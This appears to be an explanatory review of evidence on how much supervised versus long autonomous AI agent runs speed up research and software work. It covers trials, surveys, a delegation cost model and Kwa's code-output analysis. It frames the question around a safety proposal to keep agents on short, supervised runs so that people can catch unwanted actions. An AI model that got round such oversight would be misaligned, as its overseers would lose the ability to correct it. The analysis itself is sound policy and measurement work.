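# Supervised and Autonomous AI Assistance in Research: The Evidence on Productivity

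## What is being compared, and why it is hard to measure

AI assistance in research means using AI systems for the ordinary work of a research project, such as reading papers, writing code, running experiments and analyzing results. Since 2025 a growing share of that work has gone to agents, which are AI models that work toward a goal over many steps by using tools, for example to search, edit files or run code. In supervised (or interactive) use, a person follows the agent's work and can steer or correct it every few steps. In an autonomous run, the agent works from one instruction without human input until it reports back minutes, hours or days later. Many studies from 2024 to 2026 provide evidence on whether AI makes programmers and scientists more productive, but far fewer provide evidence on how much of any gain depends on long autonomous runs.

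The question matters because some proposals for AI safety would keep AI research assistants on short, supervised tasks, so that a person who looks at the work every few steps can stop a mistake or an unwanted action before the agent builds on it. Such a limit would give up whatever long runs add to what supervised use already gives. Opponents reply that this loss would be large. A company or country that accepted the limit would lose ground to rivals that did not, they argue, and science would lose results, including results on how to make AI safe. AI companies make both points about AI development in general, though not about limits on how long an agent may work. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* argues that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that automated research could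 help people solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend.

### One research task, done both ways

Training an AI model means running code on many processors for a long time, and a run can keep crashing because of the code, the data, the hardware or an obscure setting. Anthropic's essay has examples of both supervised and autonomous AI assistance in finding the cause.

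In the autonomous example, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time, isolated the debugging flag that triggered the crash, reproduced the failure and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days.

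In the supervised example, researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in live sessions to investigate similar problems, including a training run that kept crashing. Such a session is a series of small decisions about what to try next. The agent might read a log and suggest a cause, and the researcher, who remembers what changed last week, might send it to look somewhere else. The researcher's knowledge and mistakes can affect every decision. Anthropic collected 129 cases in which a researcher led a session on a detour before it got back on track.

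### Run length, task length and the ground between the modes

These examples lie toward opposite ends of a scale. Three quantities determine where a piece of work falls on it: run length, the wall-clock time an agent works without human input; the number of interventions, or how many times a human corrects, redirects or takes over from the agent during the task; and the number of agents working at once.

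Much real work falls between supervised and autonomous use. At OpenAI, over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention, so even fairly large delegated tasks were often not fully autonomous. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that academic scientists who use ChatGPT follow up on its output after about a third of their requests.

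The number of agents matters separately from the other two quantities. The software engineer Addy Osmani gives it a separate axis in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, from one agent in one thread to an orchestrating program that turns a backlog into continuous work and needs a person only when something fails. In one Anthropic project, agents put in 800 cumulative hours on an open problem in AI safety over five days, the equivalent of six or seven agents running day and night. Nobody could have followed all of that work every few steps. Adding agents therefore pushes work toward the autonomous end even when each run is short.

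Run length is easy to confuse with task length, which is how long a skilled person would need for the task. In the crash example, the run length was about two hours and the task length two to three days. Of the two most quoted figures on agent autonomy, one measures task length and the other run length. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, estimates an agent's time horizon, the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, that was nearly five hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports run lengths from actual use of Claude Code. The median run, from the agent's start to its next stop, lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

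METR's five-hour figure measures how long tasks take humans, while Anthropic's 42-minute figure measures how long the agent runs. Anthropic warns against comparing the two directly, so the gap between them doesn't show that users leave most of the agent's ability unused, though Anthropic does think people give agents less latitude than the agents could handle. A faster model finishes the same task in a shorter run, so a one-hour cap on run time would allow larger tasks as models sped up. A cap on task length, measured in human hours, would keep allowing tasks of the same size.

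### Four measures that diverge

Studies of AI assistance measure human time saved, amount of output, quality or value, and the same work can rate very differently on each.

Time saved is usually reported as a speedup, which is human time without AI divided by human time with AI on the same work. Human time with AI is easy to measure in a supervised session because the person is present throughout. In an autonomous run, elapsed time can differ from the time the person spends on the task. The engineer with the crashing jobs may have spent ten minutes on them or waited the full two hours, and the speedup would be twelve times as large in the first case. METR (2026) met this problem in a trial with open-source developers, some of whom worked on something unrelated while an agent ran and then found it hard to report how long the task had taken them. One remedy is to count only active human time,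 as in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot in which each participant had eight active hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster.

Output is the easiest thing to count and the easiest to misread. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure that Anthropic itself calls almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who gives this as a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute, worked out what eight times the code might mean for research. Suppose research output Y depends on code q_n and on everything else q_o as

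Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1−β),

where β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If β is one half and AI does nothing for the rest of the job, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the research output per person. The pace of a whole company's research also depends on computing power, and on one estimate of how much, that 2.8 shrinks to about 1.8. Longer-winded code would lower it again. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI.

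Some counts measure input rather than output. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Agent-workdays measure running time, so an agent that spends all night on a dead end adds as much to the count as one that runs all night and finds something. Kahn (2026), in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nonetheless described the figure as more than three days of "research output" for each human day.

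Quality can rise or fall while time and output improve. Developers in METR's trial said that their code, and the amount of documentation and tests they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI. At Anthropic, many staff considered Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by the middle of 2026. The two modes are hard to compare because a supervisor notices a poor choice when the agent makes it, while someone who gets back a finished run has to find it afterward. The comparison should include the time spent on that checking.

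A value gain is how much more a person's or team's total output is worth to them with AI. It is usually smaller than the speedup because people change what they do once AI makes some tasks faster. METR (2026) gives an example. An engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The same work now takes six hours, a gain of 33%. But the engineer fills the day again, writing four documents and eight pull requests. Without AI, this would have taken twelve hours, so the gain measured on the new tasks is 50%. The gain in value lies between the two. The 33% figure leaves out the benefit of shifting toward pull requests, and the 50% figure is right only if the engineer would have wanted eight pull requests even at an hour each.

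The gap widens as AI gets better at one kind of task. The table shows both of METR's cases, where value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests.

| Time for one pull request | Gain on the old tasks | Gain in value | Gain on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 1 hour to half an hour | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| Falls from 5 hours to 1 hour | +67% | +124% | +200% |

METR calls a task that someone does only because AI has made it take much less effort a "Cadillac task". Long autonomous runs are well suited to such tasks because they take so little human time. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic lists them among work that would not have happened otherwise, so they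 did not save anyone four years of work. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early that year, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question.

### Counterfactuals, trials and selection effects

The four years and the two to three days are both counterfactuals, estimates of what would have happened without the AI. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, and developers have proved poor judges even of their own speed. A randomized trial addresses this by assigning AI to people or tasks at random. If the groups are large enough, they will differ, on average, only in whether they have AI, so the results of the group without it can be used to estimate the counterfactual.

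METR's trial with open-source developers, which began in August 2025, followed this design. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. But between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they left some tasks off the list because they did not want to do them without AI. Other developers declined to join, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. This creates a selection effect, a bias that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. The missing tasks were probably the ones on which AI helps most, so METR thinks its results understate the speedup.

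Selection can just as easily make the AI look better than it is. Anthropic showed its models the 129 sessions up to the point where the researcher took a detour, and had another copy of Claude judge whether the model or the person had proposed the better next step. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, won 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic says it picked the 129 because the human choice left room for improvement, but a reader who saw only the 64% figure could conclude that the model generally chooses next steps better than researchers do.

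People choose which tasks to hand over, which skews any comparison of supervised and autonomous work based on ordinary usage records. If they hand over mostly well-specified tasks, with a goal and a test of success fixed in advance, autonomous runs will look better than they would on the rest of the work. The runs may look worse if people hand over the largest tasks.

### "AI or no AI" and "supervised or autonomous"

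The evidence comes from randomized trials, a few experiments that compare the two modes directly, benchmarks, evaluations of AI-scientist pipelines (systems that carry a project from idea to written paper with little or no human input), usage records, and surveys. Each has a known weakness. In METR's assessment, benchmarks are easy to repeat but may overstate what agents do in real use, trials are expensive and hard to translate into effects on research as a whole, usage records are subject to selection bias, and survey respondents struggle with hard numerical questions. Some of the most relevant records are also private. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

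A more basic difficulty is that most of these studies compare AI with no AI, whereas a limit on long autonomous runs would leave researchers with the same AI under closer supervision. Suppose a task takes a person 16 hours alone, two hours when supervising an agent, and half an hour when handing it over and checking the result. A study comparing the autonomous run with no AI would find a 32-fold speedup, but supervised use would already give an eightfold speedup and save 14 of the 15.5 hours. For a single task, the limit would add only 1.5 hours of work. But if the researcher has a long queue of such tasks, all worth doing, the limit would cut the number finished in an eight-hour day from 16 to four. How much the limit matters therefore depends on how many such tasks there are and what they are worth.

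People also adapt to limits. In August 2026 OpenAI put security restrictions on its Astra models, and within a week the computing power used for experiments with them fell by 59%. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI's figures measure computing power rather than results, so they can't show how much research was lost, but they suggest that counting the full value of a restricted activity as lost overestimates the loss.

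METR's fixed-task pilot comes close to the design needed to isolate the value of autonomy, since everyone worked on the same problem with a randomly assigned AI. However, it varied the model. Participants with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 active hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight. An experiment on autonomy would have to keep the people, task and model the same and vary only how often a person may step in.

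## When handing over a whole task saves time: a simple model

A person who hands a whole task to an agent still has to explain the task, check the result and deal with failures. Supervising the agent prevents some failures but takes attention throughout. Simple arithmetic shows when each arrangement saves time, and how much time a person loses by staying involved.

### One task

Suppose a task takes a person h minutes by hand. To delegate it, the person spends s minutes specifying it and later r minutes reviewing the result. Let p be the chance that the agent succeeds unaided. If the person redoes every failure by hand, the expected human time is

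s + r + (1−p)h.

With supervised assistance, the task takes a·h, where h is the time it takes by hand and a is the share of that time the person still spends. The delegation formula leaves out the agent's running time, which is reasonable only if the person has something else to do while the agent works.

Suppose a task takes three hours by hand (h = 180), specifying it and reviewing the result takes 35 minutes, and p is 0.46. The minutes are illustrative, but the 46% is OpenAI's estimate of how often its agents finished two- to four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026. Delegation then takes 35 + 0.54 × 180, or about 132 minutes on average, which is 48 minutes less than doing the task by hand.

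Delegation breaks even when p equals (s + r)/h, which is 19% here. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a 23% success rate for such tasks in March, at which delegating saves only six minutes. With the same 35 minutes of overhead, a one-hour task needs a 58% success rate to break even, and a half-hour task is never worth delegating.

Handing over a longer task can therefore save time even at a lower success rate, but agents also fail more often on longer tasks. The October success rate for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%. At that rate, handing over a six-hour task saves 91 minutes on average if the overhead stays at 35 minutes, and 56 minutes if the overhead doubles along with the task's length.

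Few people would redo three hours of work because an agent got one thing wrong. Suppose instead that a 15-minute correction and a second 20-minute review fix each failure. The expected time falls to 35 + 0.54 × 35, or about 54 minutes, compared with 35 for an agent that never failed. Correcting failures instead of redoing them by hand therefore saves 78 minutes, out of the 97 that perfect reliability would save. Without corrections, the agent would have to succeed about 90% of the time to do as well.

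A quick correction won't fix every failure. If half the corrections work and the person redoes the rest by hand, the total time is a little over 100 minutes. Even so, a correction is worth trying whenever its chance of working is above 19%.

Continuous supervision takes less of a person's time than delegation with failures redone by hand if supervising takes less than 73% of the by-hand time. To take less time than delegation with one correction, it has to stay below 30%. A limit on how long the agent runs would often produce something in between. Suppose a task would take three hours by hand, and a rule makes the agent stop three times along the way, with each stop taking ten minutes of the person's time. If the stops don't improve the success rate, human time rises from the 54 minutes needed for delegation with one correction to 84 minutes. If they catch every error early enough to make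 the later correction unnecessary, it rises only to 65 minutes.

### Missed errors and many agents

Reviewers miss things. If review catches a share c of the failures, and each failure that slips through costs L minutes later on, the expected time becomes

s + r + (1−p)[c·h + (1−c)L].

If review catches nine failures in ten and each missed one loses two working days (960 minutes), delegation with failures redone by hand takes 174 minutes, which removes almost all of the saving. With corrections instead, the total rises from 54 to 104 minutes. A more careful review catches more failures but takes longer, which raises the break-even success rate. Supervisors and people working by hand miss errors too, so only the additional errors count against delegation. In research, the time lost to a missed failure, L, can be very large, because a wrong result may shape months of later experiments before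 anyone notices.

Review time also limits how many agents one person can use. At 54 minutes per task, a person can handle about nine tasks in an eight-hour day, however many agents are running. If each run lasts two hours, about three agents fill the day, and a fourth only lengthens the queue for review. Longer runs let one person keep more agents busy, but they increase the day's output only if each task needs less attention or each run completes more work for the same amount of review.

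This limit already matters to some users. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of users of OpenAI's agent Codex manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. A second agent could do the first round of review and cut r, but the person would then need to know how often both agents miss the same error.

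### The same arithmetic with measured review times

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) puts measured review times into nearly the same formula. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of work from 44 occupations, so its tasks are broader than research. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and other experts compared the models' results with human ones without knowing which was which. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, the professionals reported that the work took a human 404 minutes on average, and reviewers checked these reports. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a result for the first time, as recorded by software.

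The researchers set p to the share of tasks on which experts preferred the model's result to the human one, which was 39% for GPT-5. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task, which made it 90 times as fast as the professionals before counting review or failures. Counting both, the expected time was 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, a speedup of only 1.12. The break-even value of p was about 28%, so GPT-4o, an older model with a p of 12.5%, would have slowed people down.

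The researchers also calculated the expected time if the person asks for a fresh attempt after each failure. It approaches (M + r)/p, where M is the model's running time, and GPT-5's speedup rises to 1.39. They point out that this understates the speedup, because a real user would change the instructions after a failure and review the next attempt faster. If a 15-minute correction fixed every failure, the speedup would be about 2.1, even with a full second review of 109 minutes.

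No one in the study worked this way; the speedups are calculated from separately measured parts. Some simplifications count against the model. The calculation requires an outright win, although the most common rating of GPT-5's losing results was "acceptable but subpar", and it leaves out the time humans spend checking their own work. Other simplifications favor the model. The calculation omits s, the time spent writing instructions, because the professionals had already written detailed ones, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average. It also does not account for the harm from catastrophic failures, the roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures that experts judged harmful or dangerously wrong. Win rates also fell as tasks got longer.

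In One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, the business professor Ethan Mollick updated the calculation for GPT-5.2, which matched or beat the professionals 72% of the time. Assuming an hour of review, he estimated a saving of three hours on a seven-hour task. Using GDPval's longer review time and leaving out time for writing prompts also saves about three hours, since 109 + 0.28 × 404 is about 222 minutes, compared with 404. Mollick advises writing better instructions and making results easier to check, and he argues that subject expertise helps with both. One reader replied that explaining and evaluating work often changes what the person wants, so time spent on a failed attempt isn't all wasted. That probably applies more to research than to most office work, since researchers often don't know at the start what a good answer looks like.

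### From tasks to whole projects

A project contains work that agents can't do, or that nobody wants to hand over. If AI makes a fraction f of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the project takes (1−f) + f/k of its former time, so the total speedup is

1/((1−f) + f/k).

This is Amdahl's law, from computing. With f = 0.5 and k = 8, the speedup is about 1.8. Even an infinitely fast agent would raise it only to 2, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. In AI research, some of that other half is spent waiting for training runs to finish.

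The table applies the formula to the three-hour task. The last two columns give the speedup of a project in which such tasks make up half or nine-tenths of the work.

| What the person does | Human minutes per task | Speedup on the task | Project speedup, f = 0.5 | Project speedup, f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redoes failures by hand | 132 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Corrects failures once, with three extra stops | 84 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
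| Corrects failures once | 54 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Only specifies and reviews; the agent never fails | 35 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 3.6 |

The three extra stops reduce the project's speedup from 1.5 to 1.4 when agents can take on half the work, and from 2.7 to 1.9 when they can take on nine-tenths. A limit on long runs therefore reduces the speedup much more when people can hand over most of the project.

### What eight times the code implies

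Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but faster coding tends to change the mix. Kwa's argument about the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic allows for this. His simplest formula, which gives 2.8 times the research output per person, is one case of a more general one:

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

U is the rise in research output per person, β is the coding share from the simple formula, which is again one half, and g is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can make up for less of everything else, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. The formula becomes Amdahl's law at σ = 0, where extra code can't make up for the rest, and the simple formula, g^β, at σ = 1.

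Nobody outside Anthropic knows the coding speedup, g, but the rise in code output, M, is public. The model links them through the equation M = g^σ × U^(1−σ), where U is the rise in research output. With M = 8, each value of σ implies values for g and U.

| σ | Implied speedup of an hour's coding | Share of time still spent coding | Research output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
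| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The last column hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute for the rest of research, researchers with fast coding tools spend their time elsewhere. Code output could then have risen eightfold only if coding became enormously faster, which frees a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all day on it, and a modest speedup is enough to raise output eightfold. The two effects almost cancel because 8 is close to e², about 7.4, the point at which small changes in σ away from 1 make no difference. At σ = 0 code output could never have more than doubled, so Kwa concludes that coding can't be tied rigidly to the rest of research. He also models AI as speeding up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, which lowers the result to between 2.3 and 2.7. His central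 estimate is about 2.5.

Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Kwa sees no conflict, because progress also depends on computing power, and so doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold rise in output per person.

The model assumes that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before the increase. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, which Kwa calls a sketchy estimate, the eightfold rise in code per person shrinks to 4.4-fold and the research gain to about 2-fold. He doubts that longer code explains much more of the rise, because code per person went from 2.5 to 8 times its old level when AI was already writing most of it. The model also assumes that researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done. They may not, because coding with agents is fun, and Kwa's colleagues at METR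 have used agents to redo all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. The model is cautious in counting only AI's help with code. A 1.3-fold speedup on other work would raise the simple estimate of the research gain to 3.2-fold.

Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thinks Kwa reads too much into a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times, and Rush thinks the argument no longer holds. At 2.5 times, the simple formula would give a gain of about 1.6. METR (2026) likewise calls code output "difficult to map to productivity in R&D".

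Readers of Kwa's essay raised other doubts. Much of Anthropic's new code probably goes into products such as Claude Code, which can be good for the company without speeding up research. The amount of merged code is also visible, so people have reason to increase it. One reader argued that anyone who finds it implausible that code substitutes so well for other work should instead conclude that researchers are spending their time badly. A developer reported that his main constraint is now good product ideas. His team tests more ideas than before but finds good ones no more often.

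The best evidence on σ comes from outside the AI companies and favors the doubters. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) but only 30% more releases (packaged versions for users). The economists estimate from this pattern that the elasticity between AI output at one stage and human effort at the next is 0.25.

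Their elasticity links successive stages of making software, while Kwa's links code with everything else a researcher does, so the two numbers may reasonably differ. But if 0.25 held at Anthropic, Kwa's formula would imply that an hour of coding had become about 270 times as productive. That is hard to believe, and it is more likely that much of the additional code is worth less than the old code.

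Demirer and colleagues also separate the interactive tools from the autonomous ones. Autocomplete and interactive agents together raised commits by 140%. Adding autonomous agents brought the increase to 180%, which is about a sixth more commits than with the interactive tools alone. For releases, autocomplete added 10% and interactive agents 20%, which accounts for nearly all of the 30% total increase. These differences are only a rough guide to what autonomous agents added, because those agents were the newest tools and developers chose when to adopt them.

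## Randomized trials with software developers

Some developers in Demirer, Musolff and Yang's data may have started using an agent just as a busy period began, which would make the tool look better than it is. Randomized trials avoid this problem by assigning access to AI at random. They also provide estimates of *a*, the time a task takes a person working with AI divided by the time it takes by hand, which is a parameter in the simple model of delegation. In the trials that timed whole tasks, estimates of *a* range from 0.44 to 1.19, where a value above 1 means that AI slowed people down.

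### Code completion, 2022 to 2024

The early trials tested supervised tools, which suggest code as a person types and let the person accept or ignore each suggestion. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers to write a small HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages. Among those who finished, the group with GitHub Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes the group without it took. The 95% confidence interval for this reduction, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 21% to 89%. The comparison leaves out about a quarter of the recruits, because only 35 people in each group finished both the task and the survey. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft or at GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that makes Copilot.

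*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) measured developers' ordinary work instead of a set exercise. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers, and the economists counted pull requests. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests per week. The standard error of 10.3 points implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 6% to 46%. The interval is wide for so large a sample because developers' weekly output varies a great deal and many with access didn't use the tool. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of developers with access signed up in the first two weeks. Less experienced developers gained more.

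*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in which 96 Google engineers each added a logging service to existing code. The 48 with AI features took 96 minutes on average, and the other 48 took 114. After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and experience with AI tools, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the time by about 21%, with a confidence interval from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase. They were testing their own company's tools on a task they had designed to fit in an afternoon.

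The companies that made or bought the tools ran all of these trials. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, counts METR's 2025 trial as the first independent randomized trial among the studies it covers.

### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI affects experts working on code they already know. The 16 developers in the study had contributed to large open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were about ten years old and had over a million lines of code, and their maintainers reviewed contributions strictly. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

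Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and broke up anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. They could use any AI tool or none on 136 tasks, and could not use generative AI on the other 110. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their own working time, including time spent on changes reviewers requested.

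Counts of pull requests or lines of code can mislead. For example, a developer who splits one piece of work into three pull requests looks more productive without having done more. This trial avoided the problem by fixing the list of tasks before randomizing whether AI would be available.

To estimate the effect, METR fitted the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε,

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is everything the equation leaves out. The forecast corrects for tasks that were harder to begin with, and e^β − 1 is the proportional change in time due to AI. The result was an increase of 19%, with an interval from +2% to +39%. Without the correction the gap would have been 34%, because chance had put slightly longer tasks in the AI group.

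### Believed and measured speed

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. METR also described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered them money for accurate forecasts, but they were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers' forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they misjudged the difference that AI made. One possible reason is that the work felt easier with AI. Some developers said it took less effort, though one noticed no change, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. If so, they were giving up speed for comfort without noticing that they were slower. METR could neither confirm nor reject this explanation.

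Developers don't always misjudge AI's effect on their speed in the same direction. The freelancers in Peng's trial guessed that Copilot had made them 35% more productive, well below the measured effect. In METR's trial, developers believed AI had cut their time by 20% when they had actually taken 19% longer, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If respondents to METR's 2026 survey made the same error, the median reported speedup of threefold would really be about twofold. But nobody has measured whether the error has stayed the same since early 2025.

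### Why AI might have slowed experts down

Becker and colleagues checked 20 possible explanations against the recordings, interviews and subsets of the data. They found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence on the other nine. The subsets are small, so they call this analysis speculative.

Overoptimism is one of the five listed factors because it explains how an optional tool could slow developers down. They could have stopped using AI if they had noticed the slowdown, but they didn't notice and kept using it.

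The developers also knew their projects very well. AI slowed them more on the kinds of tasks they rated themselves expert at, and on tasks that needed little outside documentation. One developer, who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves changes to a project), thought a task involving them would have taken three more hours without AI. Another, who looked after a specialized part of a codebase, thought no agent could do better than he did there.

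The AI had trouble with large files and with work that required unwritten knowledge. Developers described it editing unrelated parts of a large file. They also knew things that weren't in the code, for instance that an odd-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it. One said the AI behaved like a new contributor to the project.

Finally, the AI's output was unreliable. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it. METR labeled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to see how developers spent their time. With AI, they spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking things up, and a somewhat larger share idle. They also had to write prompts, and they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and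 4% waiting for it.

### Objections and replies

METR found little evidence that inexperience with Cursor caused the slowdown. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before showed a similar slowdown, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI barely changed the result. However, the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI. One person is too few to tell whether this came from skill with the tool or from having become slower at working without AI.

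Some tasks may have grown because developers who found AI convenient added tests or tidied up nearby code, which would make them slower but also mean they got more done. The developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, though a difference of that size could easily be chance. However, those who said AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than those who said it hadn't, which is evidence against this explanation. That evidence is also weak, since it depends on what people remembered about their own work.

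The timing data are more reliable. On the same tasks, screen recordings showed a 25% slowdown and self-reported times showed 24%. A few developers left assigned tasks unfinished, but those who finished everything were still 21% slower with AI. About 12% of tasks had not gone through review when the study ended, so METR had to estimate the time for later corrections. Even when it added an hour to those tasks in one group and nothing in the other, the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%. METR could not rule out an effect of task order, because developers chose the order and may have saved the no-AI tasks for when they felt fresh.

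The sample of 16 people is small, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero. The main calculation also treats the 246 tasks as independent, although tasks by the same person probably resemble one another. A version that let each developer have a different baseline speed gave a similar answer, which makes it less likely that a few unusual developers produced the result. The 16 developers still aren't necessarily representative of programmers in general, and METR never suggested that they were.

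The finding's main weakness is its age. The developers did most of the work in February and March 2025, using models that were then at or near the frontier. METR warned that later systems might well speed up the same people on the same projects, and it ran the trial again that year.

### The rerun of late 2025

The rerun is the 57-developer trial whose selection effects came up earlier. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial and 47 were new. They worked in 143 code repositories, and when AI was allowed they could use newer agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The design was otherwise much the same as in the first trial. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time per task (interval −38% to +9%), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (interval −15% to +9%).

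Negative numbers mean less time, so both groups were probably faster with AI. METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" can be misread as a slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, corrected posts that had presented the rerun as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Both intervals include zero, and METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of any improvement since the first trial.

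The table puts the trials side by side. The interval for Cui and colleagues is worked out from their standard error.

| Trial | Participants | Result with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | 95 freelancers | 56% less time | 21% to 89% less |
| Cui and colleagues, 2022–23 | 4,867 company developers | 26% more pull requests | about 6% to 46% more |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | 96 Google engineers | 21% less time | 40% less to 3% more |
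| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | 16 open-source developers | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |

The new developers gained less from AI than the returning developers. This is odd because METR had suggested after the first trial that AI would help more in small, young codebases, and the new developers' projects included more of those. The intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the difference, as could the absence of some kinds of developers and tasks from the trial.

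### Why METR distrusts its own result

METR's main worry is that the rerun is missing the developers and tasks that AI helps most. More developers than before said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay. One of the original participants was torn between wanting to help with new data and liking AI too much to give it up. A developer who did join avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, because it might be randomly assigned to be done without AI.

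A few such tasks can change the answer a great deal. Suppose AI saves 6% of the time on the tasks in the trial and 90% on the tasks that developers held back, as in the example of a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. The true saving is 23% if the withheld tasks would take up a fifth of the hours needed to do all the work by hand, and 48% if they would take up half. These figures would overstate the benefit if people take on some of the withheld tasks only because AI makes them faster.

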